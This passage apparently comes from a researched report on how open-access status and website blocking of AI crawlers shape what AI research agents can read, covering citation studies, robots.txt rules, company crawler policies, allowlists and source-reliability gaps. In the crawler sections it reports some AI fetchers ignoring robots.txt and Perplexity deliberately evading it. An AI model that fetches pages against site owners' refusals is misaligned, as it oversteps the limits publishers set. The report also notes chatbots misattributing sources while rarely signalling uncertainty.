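Two other studies use changes in access that individual authors did not choose. McCabe and Snyder (2013), in *Identifying the Effect of Open Access on Citations*, followed science journals over time and found that moving from paid to open access raised citations by 8% on average. Ottaviani (2016), in *The Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage*, studied articles that became free when a publisher's embargo ended and found an advantage of up to 19%, with larger gains for articles that were already above the median. An 8% gain is also within the confidence interval of Davis's first trial. The better-designed studies therefore disagree less than the argument between the researchers suggests, and they point to an effect between zero and about 20%.

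An average gain in citations can hide losses for some papers. McCabe and Snyder note in *Cite Unseen* that people sometimes cite a paper they know only superficially. Open access brings in new readers who may cite the paper, but it also lets some would-be citers discover that it doesn't fit their argument. Using more than 200,000 science articles, grouped by their earlier citations, McCabe and Snyder found that openness reduced citations to the weakest papers. That result fits Gargouri's and Ottaviani's finding that the strongest papers gain most.

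A study of journals that switched to open access, described on an LSE blog, found the opposite pattern. Journals in the lower three quarters of their field gained significantly in CiteScore, a measure of average citations per paper, but those in the top quarter did not. The blog's explanation is that researchers will cite the leading journals whatever their access model. How quality affects the open-access citation advantage remains unsettled.

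### Work since the 2021 review

Newer studies are larger, but most are observational. Maddi and Sapinho compared 3.5 million open papers from 2010 to 2020 with closed ones, weighting the closed group to match the open one on year, field, journal impact, funding and international collaboration. They did not assign any papers to be open or closed, although their title includes the word "randomized".

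The difference in citations depended heavily on the type of journal. In hybrid (part-subscription) journals, open papers had 70% more citations than closed papers in 2016 but only 9% more in 2020. Papers in fully open journals generally had fewer citations than closed papers, by about 15–20% for much of the decade. Many fully open journals are new, and Maddi and Sapinho suggest that well-known senior researchers find them less attractive. Weighting the closed group lowered the estimated advantage for both types of journal, so unweighted comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of openness.

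They speculate that the fall after 2016 came from the growing use of Sci-Hub, a website that distributes paywalled papers without permission. Researchers who can read closed papers there gain little from official open access. Timing may also have contributed, because the data end in March 2021 and even a paper from January 2020 had at most fifteen months to collect citations.

*Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (Taylor, 2024) compared open and closed papers among 38.7 million articles and found no open-access advantage that held across all fields and measures. The citation advantage tended to be smaller for newer papers, while the advantage in news stories, blogs and tweets stayed steady. Taylor did not adjust for paper quality, so the results don't show whether openness caused these differences.

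Open papers' citation advantage is most consistent in biology and medicine. *An analysis of the effects of open science indicators on citations* (2025) found that open French publications had 8.6% more citations overall, but the relationship was positive in medicine and biology and negative in other fields. In the hybrid journals Maddi and Sapinho studied, the advantage for 2018–2020 reached 83% in immunology and infection research, while materials engineering had a 12% disadvantage.

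Astrophysics doesn't fit this division. *Open Science in Astrophysics* reports 26% more citations for open papers after adjusting for age, length, grants and number of authors, although its coefficient of 0.210 corresponds to about 23%. Four-fifths of papers in the field are open, so the closed ones are an unusual minority and may differ in ways the adjustments don't capture.

Raw averages can also mislead. *An empirical analysis of open access citation advantages* (Lee and Shim, 2026) examined 109,759 articles in library and information science. Closed articles averaged slightly more citations overall, 18.8 against 17.9 for open articles. Yet open articles led by an average of 9.75 citations among papers from 2001–2004 and by 0.74 among those from 2020–2024. Closed articles lead overall because open articles are concentrated in recent years and have had less time to collect citations. The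 smaller gap among recent papers can mislead for a similar reason, since any group of new papers has few citations and so will show only a small gap in raw counts.

The same study found an average of 28.6 citations for green (repository) articles and 5.4 for gold ones. Age probably explains part of this difference too, but together with Maddi and Sapinho's results, the difference suggests that open papers fall into distinct groups. An agent restricted to open papers would read a mixture of well-cited papers that authors have archived and less-cited papers from newer journals.

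### How access shapes what people use

Citations reflect what researchers read only indirectly and after a delay. In a 2002 letter to *The Lancet*, the medical librarian Reinhard Wentz coined the term "FUTON bias", from "full text on the net", for the tendency of researchers and reviewers to concentrate on papers they can open online and neglect the rest. Later surveys give some idea of how common this habit is.

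*Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (Ibrahim, Liu et al., 2025) surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries. When they could not get a paper, 46% of those in richer countries (the "Global North") and 36% of those in the Global South said they gave up and used a different one. About a third in each group had submitted a paper without citing work they knew was relevant, and more than a third had narrowed a literature review because of paywalls. These self-reports from a small sample show that replacing a paper or leaving it out is an ordinary response to a paywall, but they don't show how often researchers did either.

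Researchers also have many ways around a paywall. In the Global North, the most common was to look for a preprint (52%). In the Global South, researchers relied most on Sci-Hub and the academic network ResearchGate (48% each), and 47% asked colleagues at other institutions. Emailing the author is less reliable. Among those who had tried it, 44% in the North and 26% in the South got a reply more than half the time.

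Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the requester's identity matters by sending 18,000 emails from fictional PhD students asking for paywalled papers. They randomly varied the students' apparent race and university. Race affected the response rate, but university did so only in a separate set of requests for data.

The team also found that researchers in the Global South cite paywalled papers less often than researchers in the North do, based on a database of 250 million articles. Access is a plausible reason, since 62% of the Southern respondents had institutional access to Elsevier's journals, compared with 83% of the Northern respondents. Researchers in Latin America and Indonesia also have many free local journals to cite on local questions, which may explain some of the gap.

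Researchers in Germany's well-equipped system cited Elsevier journals almost as much after losing access to new issues. Around 200 German institutions had cancelled their contracts with Elsevier, and the publisher cut off their access in July 2018. In *No Deal*, Fraser, Hobert and colleagues (2021) examined about 410,000 articles by researchers at these institutions and found that the share of references to Elsevier journals fell by only 0.4 percentage points in 2019 and 0.6 in 2020. They infer that researchers got the papers through interlibrary loans, colleagues or pirate sites.

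Although the drop was small, 66% of researchers surveyed at the University of Münster's medical faculty said they now needed more time to obtain literature. The test was also fairly mild, because many institutions kept their older issues, and papers written in 2019 mostly cite earlier work.

People outside universities have fewer ways round a paywall, and the sources they use appear to lean further towards open work. Taylor cites a 2017 study in which Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that open journals had a 47% advantage in Wikipedia references. They compared whole journals, so the figure doesn't show how much an individual article would gain from becoming free.

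Yeo, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a similar pattern in government. In a 2022 study by the policy database Overton, 70% of the articles cited in UK government policy papers were open, as were 80% of those cited in parliamentary research briefings. To tell whether open articles had a citation advantage, we would also need to know what share of the articles these writers could have cited was open. Some of the cited articles may have been open because British funders require it.

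### From human readers to agents

The best human studies find small effects, but human researchers can often get around paywalls through libraries, colleagues, pirate sites and memory. Suppose a reader cites only papers they have read, can read every open paper, obtains a fraction *r* of the closed ones, and otherwise treats the two kinds alike. An open paper will then receive, on average, 1/*r* times as many citations as a closed one. A researcher who obtains 90% of closed papers would give open papers an advantage of about 11%, which is within the range of the better studies. An agent that obtains 25% of them would give open papers an advantage of 300%, even with no preference for them. The 25% is only an illustration, but a small effect among humans doesn't imply a small one among agents.

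An agent on the public web has few of the workarounds human researchers use for paywalled papers. It usually can't borrow a paper through a library or wait a week for an author to reply. A coding agent with a university login has access closer to a human researcher's.

Davis's explanation of the trials also suggests that access will affect agents more than it affects human researchers. Most people who write scientific papers work at institutions with good libraries, so opening an article mainly adds readers outside that group. Those readers download more but rarely publish, so their reading doesn't show up in citation counts. An agent without a login has the same access as these readers, but it writes cited reports like an academic author. The 89% rise in full-text downloads may therefore be a better guide to how openness affects agents than the lack of a rise in citations.

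Open papers are over-represented in agents' reference lists, but the lists may still understate how much more agents read open papers than closed ones. An agent can cite a closed paper from its abstract alone, a possibility the model above rules out. McCabe and Snyder's argument about superficial citation then applies, because a closed paper may keep a citation it would have lost if the agent had been able to read the full text.

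Which papers are open matters for agents even if openness has no effect on citations. If authors open their strongest papers, or well-funded groups publish openly more often, an agent limited to free text will see a larger share of strong papers, or of papers from well-funded groups, than a random sample would contain. Citation counts can show that open and closed papers differ, but they measure attention, so they can't show whether the two groups reach different conclusions.

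## How do websites refuse or admit AI crawlers?

An article that is free to every human visitor may still be off limits to an AI agent, because a website can ask programs to stay away or set its server to block them. Sites that use one method often don't use the other, so a survey that checks only one can miss most refusals.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The request to stay away goes in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. A news site might publish this one:

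```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

Each group starts with one or more names, and the lines beneath apply to crawlers with those names. In the first group, the site uses `Disallow: /` to ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, not to fetch anything. The rule covers the whole site because every address on it begins with a slash. The second group opens the whole site to Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search, and to OAI-SearchBot, which does the same for ChatGPT's search results. The asterisk in the third group covers every crawler the file doesn't name, and those crawlers may fetch anything except addresses that start with /archive/.

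A crawler follows the group of rules that names it and uses the asterisk group only if no other group matches. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages for users, has no group in this file, so the asterisk group applies and allows it to read everything outside the archive. The file therefore refuses only one of OpenAI's three programs, though the site's owner may believe it blocks them all.

Matching by name also requires owners to know the names. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and that most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. An owner can avoid this problem by changing the last line of the file to `Disallow: /`. This turns the file into an allowlist, and the site then refuses every crawler except the two named in it.

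### What the companies say they obey

Large AI companies generally say that their training and search crawlers follow robots.txt. They disagree about fetchers that open a page for a user.

OpenAI says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI's earlier documentation applied robots.txt to all three of its programs, but the revised version names only two. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, says its user fetcher generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it, as Search Engine Journal reports.

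Googlebot collects pages once for several uses, so a site owner who wants to stay in Google Search but out of Gemini adds a rule for Google-Extended, a label in robots.txt that has no crawler of its own. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Google-Extended*, the label covers both training Gemini models and grounding, which means supplying a model with web pages while it answers.

| Company | Name in robots.txt | Purpose | Stated policy |
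|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | Training | Obeys |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | Search results | Obeys |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Opening pages for a user | Rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Training | Obeys |
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | Search results | Obeys |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Opening pages for a user | Obeys |
| Google | Google-Extended | Gemini training and grounding | Applies to pages that Google's crawlers collect |
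| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Search results | Obeys |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Opening pages for a user | Generally ignores the file |

The argument for exempting user fetchers from robots.txt is that a browser doesn't check the file when someone clicks a link, so a program opening a page for a user shouldn't have to either. This is persuasive when a user pastes in one address and asks for a summary, but weaker for a research agent, which may open a hundred pages that its user didn't choose and won't see. According to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the robots.txt standard doesn't clearly cover either case.

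### Which crawlers obeyed

Liu's team also tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt as promised. They set up two websites, one refusing all crawlers with an asterisk rule and the other refusing each AI crawler by name, and logged every request for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the team. Seven respected the rules, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file, and the team could not explain the visit, since they hadn't asked ChatGPT to open the site.

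In November 2024 the team tested fetchers directly by asking AI assistants to open the two sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant checked robots.txt and did not load the pages. The team then tried 23 fetchers that outside developers ran for apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one obeyed robots.txt, while 20 never requested the file, one usually skipped it, and one had a bug that made it fetch the file incorrectly.

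The result for ChatGPT-User is out of date, because OpenAI's documentation still promised compliance when the study was done. The study also didn't cover Claude-User or Perplexity-User, and PerplexityBot never visited. The study does support a contrast between large companies' training crawlers, which mostly obeyed robots.txt, and small developers' fetchers, which mostly did not. Two research agents that run the same searches may then read different pages because one developer honours robots.txt and the other never checks it, leaving the first developer's agent with less evidence.

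Published rates of "bypassing" need careful interpretation. According to Search Engine Journal, TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, counts any request to an address disallowed by robots.txt as a bypass, even if the fetcher's operator never promised to obey the file. Some AI companies have deliberately evaded robots.txt, though, and Deck names Perplexity as one.

### Blocking at the server

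Active blocking withholds the page from a crawler instead of relying on it to stay away. The server identifies the crawler by the name it gives, its network address or its browser's behaviour. Bay City News, a local news outlet in the San Francisco area, turned to active blocking after bots ignored its robots.txt (Nakashima 2026, *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign*).

An error page or a CAPTCHA gives an agent some sign that it missed something. Liu and colleagues note that some sites return fake content instead, as Cloudflare's Labyrinth product does. An agent that received such a page would log a successful fetch and might treat the text as a source.

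To estimate how common active blocking is, the same team visited the 10,000 most popular websites with an automated browser, identifying it first as ordinary Chrome and then as two Anthropic crawlers. Of these sites, 1,433 served Chrome but refused the crawlers. Another 1,487 refused the automated browser under every name, so the team could draw no conclusion about them. About 17% of the remaining sites blocked the crawlers. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses blocking based on network address or behaviour.

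Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also restricted the two crawlers by name in robots.txt. Most surveys of AI blocking count robots.txt rules, a method that would have missed the other 98%.

Many sites leave blocking to Cloudflare, which filters traffic between a website and its visitors. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting Liu and colleagues could determine in October 2024, only 107 had turned on its option to block AI bots. That option blocked ChatGPT-User but admitted OAI-SearchBot, so ChatGPT could have found a page in its search results and then failed to open it.

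Cloudflare, which serves about 20% of the web, has since changed its default. Site owners setting up a domain used to admit AI crawlers unless they opted out, but now they must actively allow them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*. This matters because few people change defaults. In Liu's survey of professional artists, 75% wanted to refuse AI crawlers, but among the 293 artists in the study with Squarespace sites, where refusing takes one click, only 17% had done it.

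Active blocking works poorly against a crawler that serves several purposes. A site that blocks Googlebot to stay out of Gemini also disappears from Google Search, which few publishers can accept. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has responded by ordering Google to let publishers opt out of the AI features in its search engine. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports that Google would offer the control worldwide, but that publishers doubted how much it would protect them once many readers stopped clicking through to their sites.

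### From blocklists to allowlists

In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and *MarketWatch*, began refusing all bots by default in robots.txt. Deck found more than 60 named bots on the *Journal*'s allowlist. They include search engine crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp.

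Other publishers have similar policies. *The Atlantic* admits bots that come with a licensing deal or bring it significant traffic. Reuters looks for a "fair value exchange", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *More news sites default to blocking AI crawlers*. When the magazine publisher People Inc. moved from a blocklist to an allowlist, the number of bots it refused rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. It also enforces the list at the server.

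Few publishers still refuse all crawlers by default. Known Agents examined the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading English-language publishers and found that about 2% do, many of them owned by News Corp. Refusing particular bots is much more common. The marketing company BuzzStream found that 79% of top news publishers block at least one training bot, and Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, reports that about 71% block at least one bot that retrieves pages for live answers. The 71% figure is a poor measure of what agents can read, because it includes publishers that refuse only ChatGPT-User or Perplexity-User, and neither OpenAI nor Perplexity promises that these bots will obey robots.txt.

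The switch from a blocklist to an allowlist matters most for little-known agents. A research agent that a university laboratory built last month can get past a blocklist because it isn't listed, but an allowlist refuses it for the same reason, along with 30,000 others. The agent may still find the publisher's articles through search engines, which the allowlist admits and whose results show a headline and a snippet. It can then cite a relevant article but can't open it, much as with a closed paper whose abstract is public.

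### The shared training opt-out

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single robots.txt rule against AI training, and Anthropic said it had begun work on support. Until then, a site had to write a separate rule for each company. The proposal is Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and its author works at Anthropic. It uses the ordinary robots.txt format but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would go:

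```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Two of these lines match any address inside the press kit folder, and the longer match takes precedence, so the site refuses training on everything except that folder. A group of rules addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk never counts as a training preference. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, no robots.txt file published before the announcement therefore expresses a training preference.

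The rule governs what a company does with a page after fetching it, so a training crawler that respects the rule may still request the page. Google-Extended already works this way. However, eight days before the announcement, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported Google's position that the robots.txt standard itself covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content.

No company honours the rule yet. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic have set no date, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that the effort is voluntary and that OpenAI's existing crawler controls will stay in place.

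The proposal also has no official status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and that the IETF receives over 1,000 such drafts a year. The IETF's working group on AI preferences has adopted two other drafts, one defining the categories of use and one specifying how to express them in robots.txt. Cooper thinks the new rule may still become the standard in practice because the four largest search and AI providers have committed to it.

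For research agents, the bigger gap is that the rule covers only training. The working group has nearly agreed on definitions of "AI training" and "search", but Cooper reports that it is still arguing over what happens when a model uses a page to answer a question, as research agents do. This use is variously called inference, grounding or AI use. Open Future (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to an earlier draft, which assumed a clean division between training a model and feeding material to a trained one. The group has since moved towards categories based on the output. According to IETF material on the change, preferences should depend on the purpose of the processing, because search engines now use AI at so many stages that a rule about the technology would also apply to ordinary search.

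Until the group settles the matter, each company decides for itself. Google will treat the shared rule as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site says otherwise, which removes the site's pages from grounding in Gemini as well as from training. Microsoft adds a separate preference for grounding, which it allows by default. A publisher that adds the three lines above to refuse training may therefore disappear from Gemini's answers but still appear in those of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation for a site to refuse training but allow grounding.

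### Journals, repositories and licensed routes

Scholarly sites block programs for some reasons that news sites don't share. A university repository exists to give papers away and has no advertising to protect, but it often runs on a small budget and modest servers. Liu and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that AI crawlers send smaller websites so many requests that the traffic resembles a denial-of-service attack, which is meant to knock a site offline. A repository that responds by blocking all programs also turns away an agent requesting a single paper, even though it may hold the only free copy. PubMed Central protects its ordinary pages by offering separate services for programs, but an agent can use these only if its developers have built a connection to them.

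Subscription publishers can control AI access through contracts as well as through their servers. Wiley, for example, restricts what library users may do with AI tools but has licensed its content to technology companies for training. A publisher that sells AI access separately has little reason to include it in a library's subscription.

Some publishers now sell that access through their own tools. Elsevier's LeapSpace is a research assistant that answers questions from the full texts of Elsevier and partner publishers. Silverchair, which hosts journals for many scholarly publishers, is piloting a connection that lets outside agents reach several publishers' content. A publisher's own tool can answer only from its collection, so a user who never looks elsewhere won't notice that a rival journal is missing. A shared connection adds licensed papers to what an agent can already find on the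 open web, if the agent's developer or the user's institution pays.

### The dispute over blocking

Publishers complain first about traffic. Known Agents attributes about 34% of pageviews on more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites to bots, and classes roughly 29% of those bots as AI-related. If AI bots open about as many pages as other bots do, they account for about a tenth of all pageviews. Publishers pay to serve those pages but can't show a bot an advertisement or sell it a subscription. Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, told Deck that bot traffic was growing astronomically while human visits to news sites fell. Evans gave no figures, and a fall in visits may have other causes, but the worry is reasonable because a reader who gets the substance of an article from an assistant has less reason to open the article.

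Robots.txt also gives publishers something to bargain with. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Alphonse Hardel, who leads content licensing at Reuters, concedes that the file is non-binding but values it because it creates friction and invites negotiation with AI companies. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, says AI companies can either pay for the company's journalism or face a lawsuit.

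Digital Medusa's *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* argues that a broadly defined opt-out blocks more than model training, and may also block the summaries, translations and assistants that people rely on to reach knowledge. It adds that small and open-source developers, who can't buy licences on the scale that OpenAI does, get little attention in the debate.

The two sides are partly talking about different programs. Publishers have the strongest case against training crawlers, which may copy a whole archive for a model that never sends a reader back. A retrieval fetcher opens a page to answer somebody's question, and it can name and link to the source. Refusing it directly hurts the person who asked, and the publisher may lose a citation. But the fetcher is also the program most likely to replace a visit, so publishers have a financial reason to refuse it even if they don't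 object to training. Charging for each fetch would address the lost revenue without closing the page, and Cloudflare is testing this as "pay per crawl". It would suit an agent that opens ten pages better than one that screens several hundred.

### What paid admission does to the evidence

When publishers admit the companies that pay them, agents from different companies can read different evidence. For example, an agent from OpenAI is on *The Wall Street Journal*'s allowlist. An agent from a company without a deal has to rely on other outlets' accounts of the same events, unless the *Journal* admits it for some other reason. Being on the allowlist doesn't by itself get an agent past the paywall, though a licence may separately grant that access.

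Licences also change the mixture of sources that the paying company's agent reads. Suppose a fraction *u* of the relevant sources is open to every agent, and a fraction *w* comes from publishers that admit only their licensee. The licensee's accessible share is *p* = *u* + *w*, and the partners' portion of what its agent can read is

*w* ÷ (*u* + *w*)

If partners publish 10% of the relevant material and 80% is open to everyone, the partners' work makes up 11% of what the licensee's agent can read, which hardly matters. If only 20% is open to everyone, their share rises to a third. A licence always gives the agent more to read, but it also makes the agent depend heavily on a few partners when most other sources are closed. An agent without the licence reads none of the partners' work, which can distort its answer in the other direction.

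AI companies have the most reason to sign deals with large publishers, because one negotiation covers many titles. A small society journal or a regional newspaper may never get an offer. If it blocks crawlers to reduce the load on its server, AI agents can no longer read it and it earns nothing in return. A university library login can restore access to some scholarly material for the university's members, where the licence permits AI use.

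Search companies can gain a similar advantage without paying. Microsoft's new preferences include a setting, DisallowExtended, that keeps a page available to Copilot and Bing but withholds it from Web IQ, the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses. A publisher that wants to appear in Bing's answers but doesn't want to supply unknown companies has good reason to choose this setting. A small developer whose agent searches through Web IQ would then lose pages that Microsoft's own assistant can still read.

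## Do reliable websites block AI more than unreliable ones, and does it change the answers?

Websites decide whether to refuse AI crawlers, so the sites that refuse may differ from the ones that don't. A common worry is that reliable news sites block AI more than unreliable ones, that AI agents therefore read worse sources, and that their answers become less accurate. There is strong evidence that reliable sites block more. The evidence that agents read worse sources is mixed, and researchers have barely tested whether blocking makes answers less accurate. Most of the studies are of chatbots with web search or Google's AI summaries, not research agents.

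### The gap in robots.txt

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It covers 4,079 sites from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which rates news outlets for political bias and factual accuracy. The study classes 3,369 of them as reputable because MBFC rates both their factual reporting and their credibility as high. The other 710 are misinformation sites, which MBFC labels as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience, and rates low on both measures. The study excludes sites that fall between these two groups.

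They then downloaded each site's robots.txt file from servers in seven locations, in case the file varied by region, and checked it for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites fewer than one. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a robots.txt file. Among all working sites, with or without the file, 58% of reputable sites and 7% of misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler entirely.

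Archived copies of robots.txt files show that the gap opened quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites blocked an AI crawler. That share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Publishers seem to react to news about particular companies. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had partly allowed its crawler began to block it.

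The gap may have changed since May 2025. Deck reports that some large publishers now refuse every crawler that isn't on an allowlist. But Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that publishers' total traffic fell after they blocked AI crawlers, and that some lifted their blocks in 2024.

### How well the gap holds up

Both groups of sites are based on ratings from one organisation, MBFC, which marks outlets down for poor sourcing and a lack of transparency. An established newspaper is likely to do well on both and also to have lawyers who protect its copyright, so the result doesn't show that accuracy itself leads a site to block AI. The reason for blocking matters little to an agent, which loses the page either way.

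Other studies find a similar gap. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual ratings refused GPTBot, compared with 8.4% with mixed ratings and 3.7% with low ratings. They also used MBFC, so their study doesn't independently check the ratings. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, examined 9,611 publishers and found that 47% of high-factual outlets and 8% of low-factual ones restricted at least one AI crawler.

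NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, provides another check, using its own ratings. In *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024) looked at the 500 news sites with the most engagement. Of the 414 that NewsGuard rated highly, 67% blocked at least one of seven AI crawlers, compared with 9% of the 23 low-rated sites. That 9% is only two sites, one of which was MSNBC. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

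Popularity could explain some of the gap, because popular sites have more staff to manage crawlers and more to lose from them. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues plotted the popularity of the sites that blocked. Reliable and misinformation sites looked alike among roughly the 10,000 most popular websites but differed below that, so the team concluded that popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. Comparing blocking rates among equally popular sites would have been more informative. The team also read the files of the 14 most popular misinformation sites and found that 4 refused an AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, although four sites is a very small number.

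Popularity is still unlikely to explain most of the gap between reliable and unreliable outlets. Across websites of all kinds, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the top thousand refused GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. That is about twice the rate, whereas in all four studies reliable outlets refuse AI crawlers about six or more times as often as unreliable ones.

The gap is much narrower for active blocking. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under a neutral name, then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. Of the sites that answered the neutral request, 16.9% of the reputable ones and 9.8% of the misinformation ones refused both crawlers. For ClaudeBot alone, the rates were nearly the same, at 24.8% and 25.6%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawlers, only one also did so in robots.txt.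 A likely reason is that hosting or security companies had set up the blocking, perhaps without the site owners' knowledge.

The 60% figure also combines blocks on training crawlers with blocks on retrieval fetchers, so it includes sites that block only GPTBot, whose pages an agent can still open to answer a question. In May 2025, 52% of reputable sites blocked GPTBot, a training crawler, and 45% blocked ChatGPT-User, a retrieval fetcher, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites blocked either one. Zhu found that high-factual outlets were 18 percentage points more likely to restrict a company's training crawler than its search crawler, compared with 4 points for low-factual outlets.

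Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, come closest to measuring the blocking an agent would meet. They followed 8,082 news sites rated by MBFC and counted a site as blocking a company only if it refused that company's search or user-facing bots. For Google, they also counted Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding. Highly rated outlets make up 54.5% of the sample but 85–97% of the sites that block, depending on the company, so they refuse these bots at least four times as often as the other outlets.

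By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had refused ChatGPT's retrieval bots at some point, but only 484 had refused Claude's. Robots.txt therefore keeps an agent that fetches pages as Claude-User out of far fewer reliable sites than one that obeys the rules for ChatGPT-User.

### What the gap would do to a random reader

If an agent picked pages at random from those it was allowed to open, the effect would be easy to calculate. Let *b<sub>r</sub>* be the fraction of reliable sites that refuse the agent and *b<sub>u</sub>* the fraction of unreliable ones. Blocking multiplies the ratio of unreliable to reliable pages by

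(1 − *b<sub>u</sub>*) ÷ (1 − *b<sub>r</sub>*)

For an agent that obeys rules against ChatGPT-User, *b<sub>r</sub>* is about 0.45 and *b<sub>u</sub>* at most 0.05, which gives 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7. If unreliable sites publish 10% of the relevant pages, their share of what the agent can open rises to about 16%. But agents rank search results rather than picking at random, and a ranking that favours well-known outlets could cancel much of this effect.

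### Are blocked outlets cited less?

Zhou and colleagues compared 2,309 news sites that blocked Perplexity's bots, at different times, with 5,427 that never did. After a site blocked the bots, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46–48%. Visits to the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more plausible that blocking caused the fall. However, the traffic figures are commercial estimates, and they count people who clicked a link, so they only indirectly measure how often Perplexity cited or read a site. About half of the visits continued, perhaps because Perplexity's user fetcher generally ignores robots.txt.

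The effect of blocking depends heavily on the AI company. The BBC has enforced its robots.txt rules and threatened Perplexity with legal action, yet some chatbots still cite it often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that over two weeks of testing, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The study suggests that these differences reflect compliance with publishers' wishes at least as much as search ability.

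The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found a similar split. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* reports that the BBC was missing entirely from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news questions. Perplexity cited the BBC widely despite the block, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the BBC's choice (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). ChatGPT's readers lost one reliable outlet but saw a lot of another, because ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers.

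Comparing sites that block AI crawlers with sites that don't can mislead. Meng Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. An Overview cited a site in Google's top ten 47% of the time if the site blocked no AI crawlers and 40% if it blocked Google-Extended. The block can't have caused the difference, because Google-Extended has no effect on Overviews. Sites that block it must differ in some other way that makes Google cite them less.

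Since 31 August 2026, websites worldwide have been able to leave Google's AI Overviews without losing their place in ordinary search, but almost none did. A week later, Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, and Meng Liu found no sign that many had left by mid-November. Many publishers that refuse to supply training data are evidently willing to be cited, so a count of training blocks overstates how much reporting is missing from Overviews.

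### The Tow Center's test of eight chatbots

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight chatbots could trace a passage to its source. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, some of which blocked the chatbots' crawlers. They gave each chatbot an excerpt from every article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results.

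The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They seldom indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times.

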